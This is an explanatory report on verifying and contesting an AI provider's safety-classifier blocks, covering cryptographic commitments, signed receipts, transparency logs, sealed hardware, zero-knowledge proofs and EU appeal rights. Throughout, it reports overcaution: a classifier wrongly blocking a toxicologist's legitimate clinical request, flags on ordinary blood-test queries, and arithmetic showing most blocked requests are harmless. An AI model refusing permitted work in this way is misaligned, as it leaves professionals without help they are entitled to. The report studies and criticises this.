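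*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes records of this kind for AI refusals. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft requires a SHA-256 or stronger hash of every prompt and forbids storing the prompt itself.

Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anyone can guess a prompt, hash the guess and look for a match. Suppose the hospital's assistant has a form that always asks the same question about four medicines from a list of 300. The number of possible prompts is

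300 × 299 × 298 × 297 ÷ 24 = 330,791,175

A computer testing a billion hashes a second would try them all in about a third of a second and reveal what the patient had swallowed.

A long prompt in the doctor's own words is much harder to guess, but someone who already knows most of it, perhaps from a leaked template, only has to guess the rest. Kamimura acknowledges the problem and suggests access controls, rate limits and deleting the records after a time. Those measures may stop outsiders, but the provider holds the hashes, so its own staff could still test guesses.

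### Adding a secret random value

The remedy is to mix a long random value into the hash. Call the text m and the random value r. The commitment is

c = Com(m, r) = HMAC-SHA256(r, m)

where HMAC is a standard way of hashing a text together with a key. If r is 256 bits long and new for each request, it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Someone who guesses the toxicologist's prompt exactly still cannot confirm the guess without r.

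A commitment needs two properties:

- Hiding. Without r, the commitment gives away nothing useful about the text. For any two texts m₀ and m₁, and any practical test A that looks at a commitment and answers 0 or 1, |P(A(Com(m₀, r)) = 1) − P(A(Com(m₁, r)) = 1)| ≤ ε, where ε is too small to matter.
- Binding. Nobody can in practice find two different texts, m ≠ m′, and values r and r′ such that Com(m, r) = Com(m′, r′).

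If someone steals the commitment, its hiding property protects the patient. Its binding property protects the provider, because the hospital cannot substitute a more innocent prompt that still matches the commitment.

The hospital's software could choose the random value r and send it with the request. The provider would compute c from the text its classifier read, then discard r together with the prompt. If the provider kept r, its staff could test guesses at the prompt as easily as with a plain hash, so the ZDR promise has to cover r too.

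The hospital also has to save the request exactly as it sent it. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), another Internet-Draft, gives detailed rules for this because common software writes the same request in different ways. One program might store the µ in "50 µg" as a single character and another as a six-character code. Both versions look the same on the doctor's screen but have different hashes, so a software update could cause an honest hospital to fail the check.

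### A receipt for the toxicologist

A commitment does not show who made it or what the provider decided about the text. The provider can add both by signing a receipt that states its decision. It signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Once the hospital has the signed receipt, it can prove it if the provider later changes the contents.

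The receipt for the toxicologist's first block might contain these invented values:

| Field | Value | Use in a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | 9e41…c07b | Fixes the text without revealing it |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 02:24:07 UTC | Matches the block to the hospital's log and the patient's admission |
| Reason code | Biology rules, August 2026, toxicology section; clinical exemption not applied | Stops the provider from changing its reason later |
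| Classifier version | Reference number | Tells a reviewer which classifier to examine |
| Verdict | Refused before any answer | Separates a refusal from a fallback |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Shows that the provider issued all of the above |

The commitment should cover everything the classifier read, not only the last message. Otherwise the hospital could prove what the toxicologist typed but not what was in the chart that may have triggered the block.

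Both Internet-Drafts would need changes to give the hospital this receipt. Chueayen's format has fields for the request hash, model, outcome, policies, time and signature, but none for the classifier version, and software that follows the format must reject any receipt with an unknown field. The format defines "blocked" as not sending the request to the model provider, so it is better suited to a company's filter in front of someone else's model than to a provider's own classifier. It also has no outcome for a fallback.

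Kamimura wrote the other draft with a different complaint in mind. In January 2026, xAI's model Grok produced millions of harmful images while the company maintained that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check that claim. Kamimura's records would help a provider show that it had refused a request, but the fields a customer would need to contest the refusal (the policy, the risk category and the reason) are all optional. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a package of these records as evidence.

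### How the reviewer checks the text

When the hospital appeals, it gives the reviewer the receipt, the text m and the random value r. The reviewer then:

1. gets the provider's public key from a trusted source, not from the receipt, since a forger could include a key of their own;
2. checks the signature on the receipt;
3. computes HMAC-SHA256(r, m) and compares it with the commitment;
4. reads the text and decides whether the rule in the reason code covers it.

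The first three steps take a computer a fraction of a second. If they succeed, the reviewer knows that the hospital did not edit its log after the block.

A harmless prompt is much stronger evidence when it matches the commitment, because a dishonest hospital can then fool the reviewer only if it disguised the request before the classifier saw it. Suppose one dishonest hospital in 20 had done that. A reviewer who began with odds of 9 to 1 that the hospital is honest would raise them to 9 ÷ 0.05, or 180 to 1, on seeing a matching harmless prompt. Some doubt remains because a commitment cannot detect disguise.

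Redaction becomes harder because removing even the patient's name makes the comparison fail. The provider could avoid this by committing separately to each part of a request, with a new random value for each. A patient form might have one commitment for the name, one for the medicines and one for the question. The hospital would reveal the medicines and the question but not the name, and the reviewer would see that one part was missing. This works best with forms, because in free text the name may appear in the middle of the sentence that explains why the doctor asked.

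A commitment to an answer that the provider withheld would not help, because the hospital has no copy to reveal.

### What else a decision record needs

A valid receipt can still record a bad decision. Chueayen states that a receipt proves only that the key's holder vouched for the listed fields at the stated time, not that the policy was appropriate or the process fair.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) lists ten questions for checking whether a record contains what a later reader needs to explain a decision, know how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. The table applies shortened versions of these questions to the toxicologist's receipt.

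| What a reader needs to know | What the receipt supplies |
| --- | --- |
| What was claimed, and by whom | The classifier put the request under the toxicology rule |
| Why the answer was not obvious | A hint, in the mention of the clinical exemption |
| What material the decision used | The full text, once the hospital reveals it |
| Who or what decided | The classifier version |
| Which rule applied, and how | The rule, but not why the exemption failed |
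| What the result was, and how long it lasts | The refusal, but not how long the flag counts |
| What the result does not establish | Nothing |
| What must stay true for the result to stand | Nothing |
| Whether anyone can repeat the decision | Nothing |
| Where and on what grounds to challenge it | Nothing |

The provider could fill most of the gaps with standard sentences. It could state that a block is not a finding that the user meant harm, which would matter to the toxicologist if her manager read the receipt. It could promise to drop flags made under a rule it later narrows, as Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August 2026. It could also say until what date it will keep the old classifier for testing, and give the address for appeals.

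Recording the reason at the time of the block also limits what the provider can argue later. Brandes describes a rule in American administrative law that courts judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency may later expand on those reasons but may not add new ones. The rule does not bind AI companies, but a reviewer could adopt it. Then a provider that had blocked the toxicologist under its toxicology rule could not defend the flag two weeks later by claiming it had suspected a stolen password.

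Automatic format checks are a weak safeguard. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 versions, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank. The proportions mean little because Brandes designed both the records and the defects, but the blank record suggests that checking receipts by machine alone is risky.

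Stricter checks would catch the blanks, but a false record can pass any check of the record alone. Exposing it takes outside evidence, such as a second record written by someone the decision-maker does not control. The hospital's log is such a record for the text of the prompt. The hospital has no equivalent for the classifier version, so it would need separate proof that this classifier ran and produced the verdict.

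### Putting the receipts in a log

A provider that signs receipts can still cheat. It could sign a second receipt for the same block, with an earlier time and a better reason, and show that one to the reviewer. It could also leave embarrassing blocks out of the records it gives an auditor. A tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion, makes both harder.

This kind of log already exists for website certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), describe how it works and note that it could hold any kind of data. Their log uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the rules are

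- for a receipt: x = H(0 ‖ receipt)
- for a pair: H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and 1 are one-byte labels that stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a receipt. The last hash, called the root, depends on every receipt in the log. A log of seven receipts looks like this:

```
                 root
               /      \
             k          l
           /   \       /  \
          g     h     i    x7
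         / \   / \   / \
       x1  x2 x3 x4 x5  x6
```

Suppose the toxicologist's receipt is the fourth. To prove that it is in the log, the provider sends the hospital three hashes: x3, g and l. The hospital computes x4 from its own receipt and works upwards:

- h = H(1 ‖ x3 ‖ x4)
- k = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)
- root = H(1 ‖ k ‖ l)

If the result equals the root the provider published, the receipt is in the log. The hospital learns nothing about the other six receipts except a few hashes.

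The proof stays small because each additional hash doubles the number of receipts it can cover. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) receipts needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Sending the hash of every receipt would take about 33.6 million bytes. A log of about a billion receipts needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that the current log contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. The proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million receipts. A hospital that saved the log's root on the day of the block can use this proof two weeks later to check that the provider has only added to the log.

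The log also makes it possible to detect a missing receipt. In the certificate system, a log immediately returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and anyone who has the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. An AI provider could do the same with the receipt. If the provider could not prove that the receipt was in the log, the hospital would have signed evidence that the provider had broken its own rules.

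Kamimura adds a test for missing decisions. The provider records an attempt before any safety check begins, and afterwards records exactly one outcome for it, so that

attempts = refusals + answers + errors

An auditor who found an attempt without an outcome would know that something is missing. But the totals would still match if the provider removed an attempt together with its outcome, so the records need to be kept in a tamper-evident log. A request that the provider never recorded would leave no trace. The test would also have missed the hidden safeguard that Anthropic briefly put on Fable 5, because the model still answered and the log would have shown an ordinary answer.

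A log of decisions records what a classifier decided about a text, whereas Anthropic's log of staff access to retained conversations shows only who opened it.

### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A provider can keep two Merkle trees, even if each is built correctly. It could show the hospital a log that contains the toxicologist's receipt and show a regulator one that omits it. Each log would pass every check on its own, and the hospital and the regulator would notice only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log's operator can cheat in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. That works poorly in a dispute where the log's owner is one of the parties.

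Witnesses reduce the need for trust. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness is an outside computer that stores the last root it signed for a log. When the log publishes a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. The reviewer accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

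If there are M witnesses and each root needs N signatures, any two roots share at least 2N − M signers. An honest witness would refuse to sign a root that conflicts with one it has already signed. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 8, at least one witness would therefore have to cheat or fail for two conflicting roots to both get enough signatures, and with a threshold of 11, at least seven would. A higher threshold is safer against fraud, but it then takes fewer broken machines to halt the log.

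transparency.dev reports 15 such devices in the hands of custodians around the world. One team built and runs the network, however, and the article itself calls for more independent groups. For a log of safety blocks, suitable witnesses might include a hospital association, a university and a data protection authority, because they would have little reason to help an AI company hide a receipt.

The witnesses check only that entries are added to the log and never changed or removed. They don't see the prompts or judge the receipts, so they would sign a log full of false reason codes if it passed that check.

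### Message franking in encrypted messaging

Facebook met the problem of the unreadable text in a different setting. Its encrypted chats kept the company from reading messages, but a person who received an abusive one still needed to report it, and Facebook had to know that the person had not made it up. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes the solution, called message franking after the stamp a post office puts on a sealed letter:

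1. The sender's app picks a random 256-bit value N, puts it inside the message M, and computes a tag T = HMAC-SHA256(N, M).
2. The app encrypts the message and sends it to Facebook with T. Facebook cannot read the message. It computes its own stamp R = HMAC-SHA256(K, T ‖ context), where K is Facebook's secret key and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks T. If the tag does not match, the app discards the message without displaying it.
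4. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook M, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T and R and knows whether the message is genuine.

T is a commitment and R is a receipt for it. The recipient decides whether Facebook sees the text. Meta, Facebook's parent company, made encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger in 2023 and told users in *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) that nobody else can see a message unless they choose to report it.

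Facebook described its security goals informally. According to *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018), Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart gave the first formal treatment in 2017 and proved that Facebook's main design met their definitions. They required receiver binding, which means that a recipient cannot report a message nobody sent, and sender binding, which means that a sender cannot deliver an abusive message that the recipient is unable to report.

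Facebook's separate method for photos and videos did not provide sender binding. Because the encryption did not bind a file to one image, Dodis and colleagues could build a single encrypted file that opened as an abusive image with one key and as a harmless image with another. The attacker sent the file twice, once with each key. When the recipient reported the conversation, Facebook's system treated the two attachments as duplicates and kept only the harmless one, so its moderators never saw the abusive image. Facebook changed its servers and paid the researchers a reward.

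A hospital's attachments carry the same risk. If the provider's receipt contained only a file's storage number or a hash of an encrypted copy, someone could later dispute which chart the classifier had read, so the provider should commit to the decrypted contents.

The hospital's software should also check each receipt on arrival, as the recipient's app does. It has m and r, so it can recompute the commitment immediately. If the provider has committed to a different text, whether by fault or on purpose, the hospital finds out that night, while both sides can still investigate, rather than during a review.

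*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) notes that earlier franking schemes let users report only individual messages, although one lets them reveal just part of a message. The paper extends franking to whole conversations. If a provider suspected a hospital of sending slight variations of the same dangerous question, the hospital would need something similar to prove the order of its requests and show that it had left none out.

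### What differs for an AI provider

The provider's task is easier than Facebook's in one respect. Facebook stamps a tag for a message it cannot read, so it relies on the recipient's app to check the tag. An AI provider has the full text in memory while the classifier runs, so it can compute the commitment itself and needs no special encryption.

A stamp that only Facebook can check is good enough when Facebook judges between two users, because it has no obvious reason to favour either. Here the provider is also a party to the dispute, so a hospital challenging it needs a receipt that someone else can check, which requires a public-key signature.

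Signatures can weaken the hospital's privacy. Facebook wanted reports to be deniable, meaning that nobody outside the company could prove a leaked message was genuine. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation methods for encrypted services, explains that franking keeps messages deniable to everyone except the moderator. With a public signature, a thief who stole the hospital's prompts, random values and receipts could prove to a newspaper what a doctor had asked about a patient. The provider could avoid this by sharing a secret checking key only with an independent reviewer, but then the hospital could not check the signature. Since the hospital needs to catch a faulty receipt early, a public signature is probably the better choice, as long as the hospital stores the random values apart from the prompts.

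### Metadata and lost random values

Even if nobody opens the commitment, a receipt can show that a particular hospital asked about poisons at 02:24, and a local reporter might connect that with an ambulance call. Kamimura warns that timestamps expose patterns of activity and that session numbers link requests.

The provider can limit what a public log reveals by publishing only the hashes of receipts and giving the receipts to the customer. An outsider could not guess a receipt from its hash, because each receipt contains a commitment that looks random. The log would still show how many receipts the provider had added and when, so the provider could add them in hourly batches.

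A hospital that loses r cannot open its commitment, even if it still has the prompt. No one can reconstruct r, and a provider that has kept its promise has no copy. The hospital should back up the random values as carefully as the log.

Losing the prompt while keeping r is sometimes less serious, because the hospital can recover the prompt by guessing, as an attacker could with a plain hash. If the toxicologist remembers roughly what she typed, the hospital can test thousands of possible wordings against the commitment until one matches. This is realistic for a short question entered in a form but hopeless for a long conversation with a chart attached.

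### Deletion and personal data

A log that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with a legal right to have personal data erased. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, addressed this conflict in its final guidelines on blockchains, which are also records that can only be added to. Organisations must still collect no more data than they need, limit how long they keep it, and honour requests for erasure and correction.

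PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that under the guidelines a plain hash is generally too weak to keep personal data confidential on a public blockchain. A hash with a secret value is better but still counts as personal data. Chueayen likewise tells organisations to treat the request hash as potentially personal data. The GDPR may therefore still apply after a provider replaces the prompt with a commitment.

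It is less clear whether the commitment is still personal data after the hospital deletes both the prompt and r. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton (2026), the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation treat data as anonymous only if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. A commitment on its own might then count as anonymous, because nobody can test a guess against it any more. A receipt with a time, a hospital's name and a reason code is much easier to link to a patient.

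The type of commitment may matter too. An HMAC commitment hides the text because breaking it would take an impossible amount of computing. With a perfectly hiding commitment, every possible text has some random value that would give the same c, so once the real random value is gone, even unlimited computing power could not single out the right text. But no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so binding then depends on the limits of computing.

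Whatever the legal answer, a provider can design the log so that it rarely has to delete individual entries. It can keep names and reason codes out of the published part, start a new log every few months, and delete each old log after the deadline for appeals. If a patient asks for erasure, the hospital can delete its own prompt and random value and leave the log intact. But this also destroys the hospital's evidence for an appeal, so it should first check whether a warning is still open.

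### Users who never get the receipt

The provider sends the receipt to the hospital's software, and the toxicologist may never see it. If the hospital blames her for the warning, she cannot prove what she typed without the receipt and a random value, both of which the hospital holds.

The hospital could fix this by giving her the receipt and r for each of her blocked requests. The receipt reveals little, and r is useless to anyone who doesn't know the text and can't guess it. She could then prove the wording to an internal reviewer, even if someone in the security team had altered the log. The hospital might object that she could also prove it to a journalist, but she would have to breach her patient's confidence to do so.

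When a nurse's request passes through several companies, the receipt can get lost at each step. The company that sells her medical-records software might receive it and discard it as technical data. The software may also have rewritten her question before sending it to the model. The receipt would then match only the rewritten text, and she could not use her own wording to prove what was blocked. Each company would have to pass on the receipt together with the exact text it sent.

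## Checking that the classifier ran as the provider says

The toxicologist's receipt and original text show a reviewer what she asked. The receipt also names a classifier version and a verdict, but the reviewer has only the provider's signature as evidence for either. The receipt would look the same if the provider had loaded the wrong version on one server or blocked the request for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

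A reviewer can check the verdict by rerunning the classifier on the text, by relying on hardware that signs a statement about the program it ran, or by verifying a mathematical proof of the result.

### Running the text again

If the same classifier blocks the same text again, the verdict on the receipt is probably genuine. The hospital has to supply the text, because the provider has deleted it. If the provider runs the test, it handles the patient's details a second time. An independent reviewer could run the test instead, but the provider would have to give the reviewer access to the classifier, which it keeps secret from attackers.

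The provider also needs to have kept everything that affected the verdict:

- the classifier's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds to a text;
- the threshold at which a score leads to a block;
- any instructions that the provider's software added to the request;
- information about the account, if it influences decisions, as Anthropic's "account trust signals" might;
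- the software and the type of chip.

Most of this takes little space to store. A classifier with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Keeping an old type of chip in working order is harder. The provider could also cheat by testing a different version from the one it used. To rule this out, it should hash the weights and settings on the day it starts using a classifier and put the hash in the tamper-evident log. The reviewer can then hash the stored copy and compare the two hashes.

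Checking a past block requires the version of the classifier that made it. Anthropic's August 2026 biology classifier would pass many prompts that the July version blocked. The July version enforced broader rules, so this difference would not prove that it had malfunctioned. Running a prompt through the newer version can only show whether the provider would block it today.

### Why the score can change

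Even the same classifier may score the same text differently on two runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, adding them in that order gives about 0.2002, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 before subtracting 0.1 gives about 0.2012. A 32-bit format shrinks the difference to about 15 billionths, but greater precision doesn't guarantee identical results.

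A large classifier does billions of additions for each prompt. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of AI models, the order of these additions often depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on how busy it is. In some models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other people's requests can affect which parts handle it. The toxicologist's score at 02:24 might have depended slightly on other people's requests.

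These differences matter only near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.800, and the scores from repeated runs of one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the average score is 0.801, about 16 runs in 100 fall below the threshold and let the request through. If the average is 0.803, about one run in 740 does. At an average of 0.910, the reviewer would never see a different verdict in practice.

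The reviewer should therefore run the text many times and compare the scores as well as the verdicts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models, measuring shifts in the probability of each token even when the text stays the same. If the verdict flips in a sizeable share of runs, the provider should remove the flag, because a hospital's access should not depend on how busy a server was.

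Providers can prevent much of the variation with software that adds numbers in the same order no matter how busy the server is. *DiFR* explains that if the model, software and chip all stay the same, a checker can run the text through the model once and expect an exact match. But large services often mix several types of chip and software, so the receipt would have to record which ones handled the request.

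A repeat run also cannot show that the provider used the stored classifier at the time. It shows only that this classifier would have blocked the text.

### Running the classifier in sealed hardware

Confidential computing produces evidence about the program while it is running. The provider puts the classifier in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. For the toxicologist's request, the process could work like this:

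1. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash. This signed statement is the attestation, and anyone can trace its signature back to the chip maker.
2. The hospital's software checks the signature and looks for the hash in a published list of approved programs.
3. If the hash is there, the software encrypts the request so that only the sealed environment can open it.
4. Inside, the program decrypts the text and runs the classifier and the model.
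5. The environment signs the receipt with a key that never leaves it, sends back an encrypted reply and deletes the text.

The fifth step matters most for an appeal, because it ties the verdict to a particular program. The hospital should save the attestation with the receipt, since the environment may lose its key when it restarts.

The protection must also extend to the graphics chips that AI models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that encrypts the connections between the main processor and the graphics chips. A graphics chip releases the keys for a session only after its attestation passes. The prompt, the answer and the model's weights stay protected throughout.

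The chip hashes the software present at launch. If the program fetches its threshold from a settings server after launch, the attestation does not cover the threshold, and the provider could tighten the filter without changing the hash. The hash therefore has to cover the weights, the threshold and the instructions as well as the program.

### Private AI systems from Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI

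Google's Private AI Compute, which lets phones use larger models in Google's data centres, already runs safety filters in sealed hardware. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on an audit that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit. The paper describes "AI Safety Modules" that check the model's answer against Google's policies before it returns to the phone.

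Google, not the phone, checks the filters' attestation. The phone encrypts its request with a public key, and Google's key store uses the matching private key only after another Google service has approved the receiving server's attestation. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. That is a serious limitation in an appeal, where the other side is the company itself. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

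Meta uses sealed hardware for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's device compares the attestation with a ledger that a third party keeps, then sends a request that Meta cannot decrypt. NCC Group (2025) audited this system and examined proofs covering both the software and the models' written instructions. An AI provider's proofs should also cover both for its classifier, because changing the instructions can alter a verdict as much as changing the software.

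Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended its private AI system to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple goes further by promising to publish all the programs for inspection. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware it uses. For components that could leak data, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors, so that a single dishonest chip maker could not fake it.

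Other companies cannot simply copy these designs. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, notes that Apple's original system and Google's depend on proprietary hardware.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company began testing a service that processes customers' prompts in attested environments. Only a small group of business customers has access, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. It has not announced a price either, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report.

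In his 2026 USENIX talk, OpenAI's Tetali argues that such systems can support strong safeguards without routine human access to customers' data and offer guarantees that outsiders can audit. He lists appeals and deciding where the boundaries of trust should lie among the challenges. If OpenAI sealed its classifier this way, its staff could prove which program had blocked the toxicologist but still could not read her question.

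### What the hospital still has to trust

The chip maker could sign a false attestation or build a chip that leaks data. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because some hardware has to process the readable text. Methods for computing on text that stays encrypted are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models.

The hospital also needs someone to inspect the program. A hash on a list shows that the provider approved the program, but not what the program does. Apple can publish its software for anyone to study, but a provider that published its biology classifier would let attackers test prompts on their own copy until one passed. An independent laboratory could examine the classifier in confidence and sign its hash.

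Every update to the classifier changes its hash. If the provider updates it weekly, the laboratory has to inspect a new version each week, or the hospital has to accept some versions unchecked. The provider must also keep old versions until the deadline for appeals has passed.

Encryption does not stop every leak. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to protect against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers data from clues such as how long a calculation takes. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says users also have to trust outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems. The hospital's dispute is about the abuse-monitoring system.

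Sealing a classifier slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The slowdown for a safety classifier would probably be closer to the smaller model's. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which unprotected machines switched between models faster and handled more requests, so a provider that runs several classifiers in turn on one chip might notice a larger slowdown.

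### Proving the verdict without showing the text

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. If the statement is false, the prover has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

For the toxicologist's block, the provider would prove that it knows a text m, a random value r and a classifier W for which

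Com(m, r) = c, Hash(W) = h and F(W, m) = block

Here c is the commitment on the receipt, h is the classifier's hash in the log, and F is the calculation that turns a classifier and a text into a verdict. W includes the threshold as well as the weights. The three parties know different things:

- The provider, as prover, knows m, r and W while it handles the request.
- The hospital knows m and r, but not W.
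- The reviewer, as verifier, knows only c, h and the verdict.

If the proof passes, the reviewer knows that the classifier in the log blocks the text on the receipt. The reviewer sees neither the classifier nor the text, so the patient's details stay private.

*NanoZK* (2026) shows how to split the proof by layer. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The prover commits to the numbers between the layers and proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once. The verifier checks the proof of every layer and checks that the weights match the model the provider announced. Each layer's proof takes about 6.9 kilobytes for models up to 768 numbers wide. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers of that width, so its proof would take about 83 kilobytes.

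Proofs for larger models take much longer to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Producing one proof took 388.3 seconds, or about six and a half minutes. The proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. At that production speed, a provider with 1,000 blocks a day would need about four and a half machines running around the clock just to produce the proofs.

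The same paper proposes a much faster method. The prover commits to all the intermediate numbers, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a sample of them for checking. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the evidence grows to about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights and intermediate numbers. A provider with a secret classifier would have to limit how often anyone could request a sample. The intermediate numbers might also reveal something about the patient.

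Another kind of proof concerns how a company trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs take for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations and adding up the times. Work on the same hardware took up to 70 times as long when other users were sharing it. The company needs to commit to the weights only once per model, when it releases the model, and can reuse that commitment in later audits. A provider could likewise commit once to each version of its classifier.

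Under ZDR, the provider would have to produce the proof at the time of the block, before it deletes the prompt. The hospital still has the text after that, but it can't produce the proof itself because it doesn't have the classifier. If the proof took six minutes to produce, the provider would have to hold the toxicologist's prompt in memory for six minutes longer than it otherwise would. The hospital could send the text back later for a proof, but it would then have to show the provider the text it wanted to protect.

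Rounding is a problem here too. Proof systems often replace a model's ordinary arithmetic with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places. The proof would then apply to a slightly altered classifier, which might label a borderline prompt differently. The provider could avoid this by using the same arithmetic in its live classifier.

| Check | What it proves | Who sees the text | Cost | What the reviewer still has to trust |
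| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat run | The stored classifier blocks this text, apart from small variations in the score | Whoever runs the test | Low; storage and an old machine | That the provider used this version on the night |
| Sealed hardware | A particular program produced the verdict | Nobody, if the hardware works as designed | Under 7 per cent slower for an 8-billion-weight model | The chip maker, the program's inspectors and the updates |
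| Zero-knowledge proof | The classifier in the log blocks the text on the receipt | Only the provider's computers, during the request | About six and a half minutes for a 7-billion-weight model | The cryptography, and the provider's description of the classifier |

### When the procedure is right and the decision is wrong

Suppose the toxicologist's block passes every check. Repeated runs give her question a score of 0.910 against a threshold of 0.800, and the hardware's signature and the proof are both valid. The reviewer now knows that the provider applied its August 2026 classifier to her exact words. But the classifier may still have mistaken medicines that a patient had swallowed for medicines that someone planned to give, and these checks can't detect that mistake if the classifier makes it every time.

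Even when the classifier ran correctly, a block can be weak evidence that a request is dangerous. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 5 per cent of the blocked requests are dangerous.

The checks cannot show that the rule is reasonable either. They would have confirmed even Fable 5's early fallbacks on ordinary blood tests.

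These checks do help when the provider has made a technical mistake. Suppose one of its servers was still running the July classifier in November and handled the toxicologist's request. The attestation would show the wrong hash, and the August classifier might pass her question in a repeat run. The provider should then remove the flag, and nobody would need to decide whether the question was dangerous.

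If the hospital complains that the classifier misread its doctor's question, it gains little by hiding the text from the reviewer, who has to read the question to judge the complaint. The easiest check is then to run the classifier again, and the reviewer can learn more by changing one part of the request at a time. If the score fell from 0.910 to 0.300 without the patient's chart, the chart probably triggered the block. The hospital would then know which part of the request to defend, and the reviewer could consider whether the rule should cover a chart like that one.

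## Which blocks EU law lets users challenge

The hospital's appeal can fail despite good evidence if the provider has no duty to hear it. In the European Union, that duty could come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that handle their users' content, or from the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions about individuals. Both laws were written before ChatGPT existed, and they cover account suspensions more readily than single safety blocks.

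### What counts as content moderation

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information for other people. The final text published by the Council of the European Union defines content moderation as activity aimed at detecting, identifying and addressing content that is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. This includes automated activity and account suspensions. The content must come from a "recipient of the service", which can be a person or an organisation, so both the toxicologist and the hospital could qualify.

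A classifier's block on a user's prompt seems to fit this definition because the user wrote the prompt, but a block on the answer fits less well because the model wrote it.

Even if a block counts as content moderation, the user may have no right to an explanation or an appeal. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that the definition of content moderation mainly determines what providers must report publicly. Users have individual rights only if the restriction is on a closed list, and those rights also depend on the type of service.

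| Type of service | What it does | What it owes a blocked user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduit or caching service | Transmits information, or stores it briefly to speed up transmission | Clear terms, fairly applied |
| Hosting service | Stores information that a user provides, at the user's request | The same, plus a statement of reasons |
| Online platform | Hosts information and also makes it public at the user's request | The same, plus a complaint system and access to outside dispute bodies |
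| Online search engine | Searches, in principle, all websites | Clear terms, fairly applied; a statement of reasons only if search engines count as hosts |

The duty in the first row comes from Article 14, which applies to every intermediary. The provider must describe its moderation methods in its terms, including any algorithms and human review, and enforce its rules objectively and proportionately. It does not have to explain individual decisions. Husovec gives the example of a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites close to their readers. Such a network can scan clients' files for child abuse images and restrict their accounts without giving reasons or hearing appeals.

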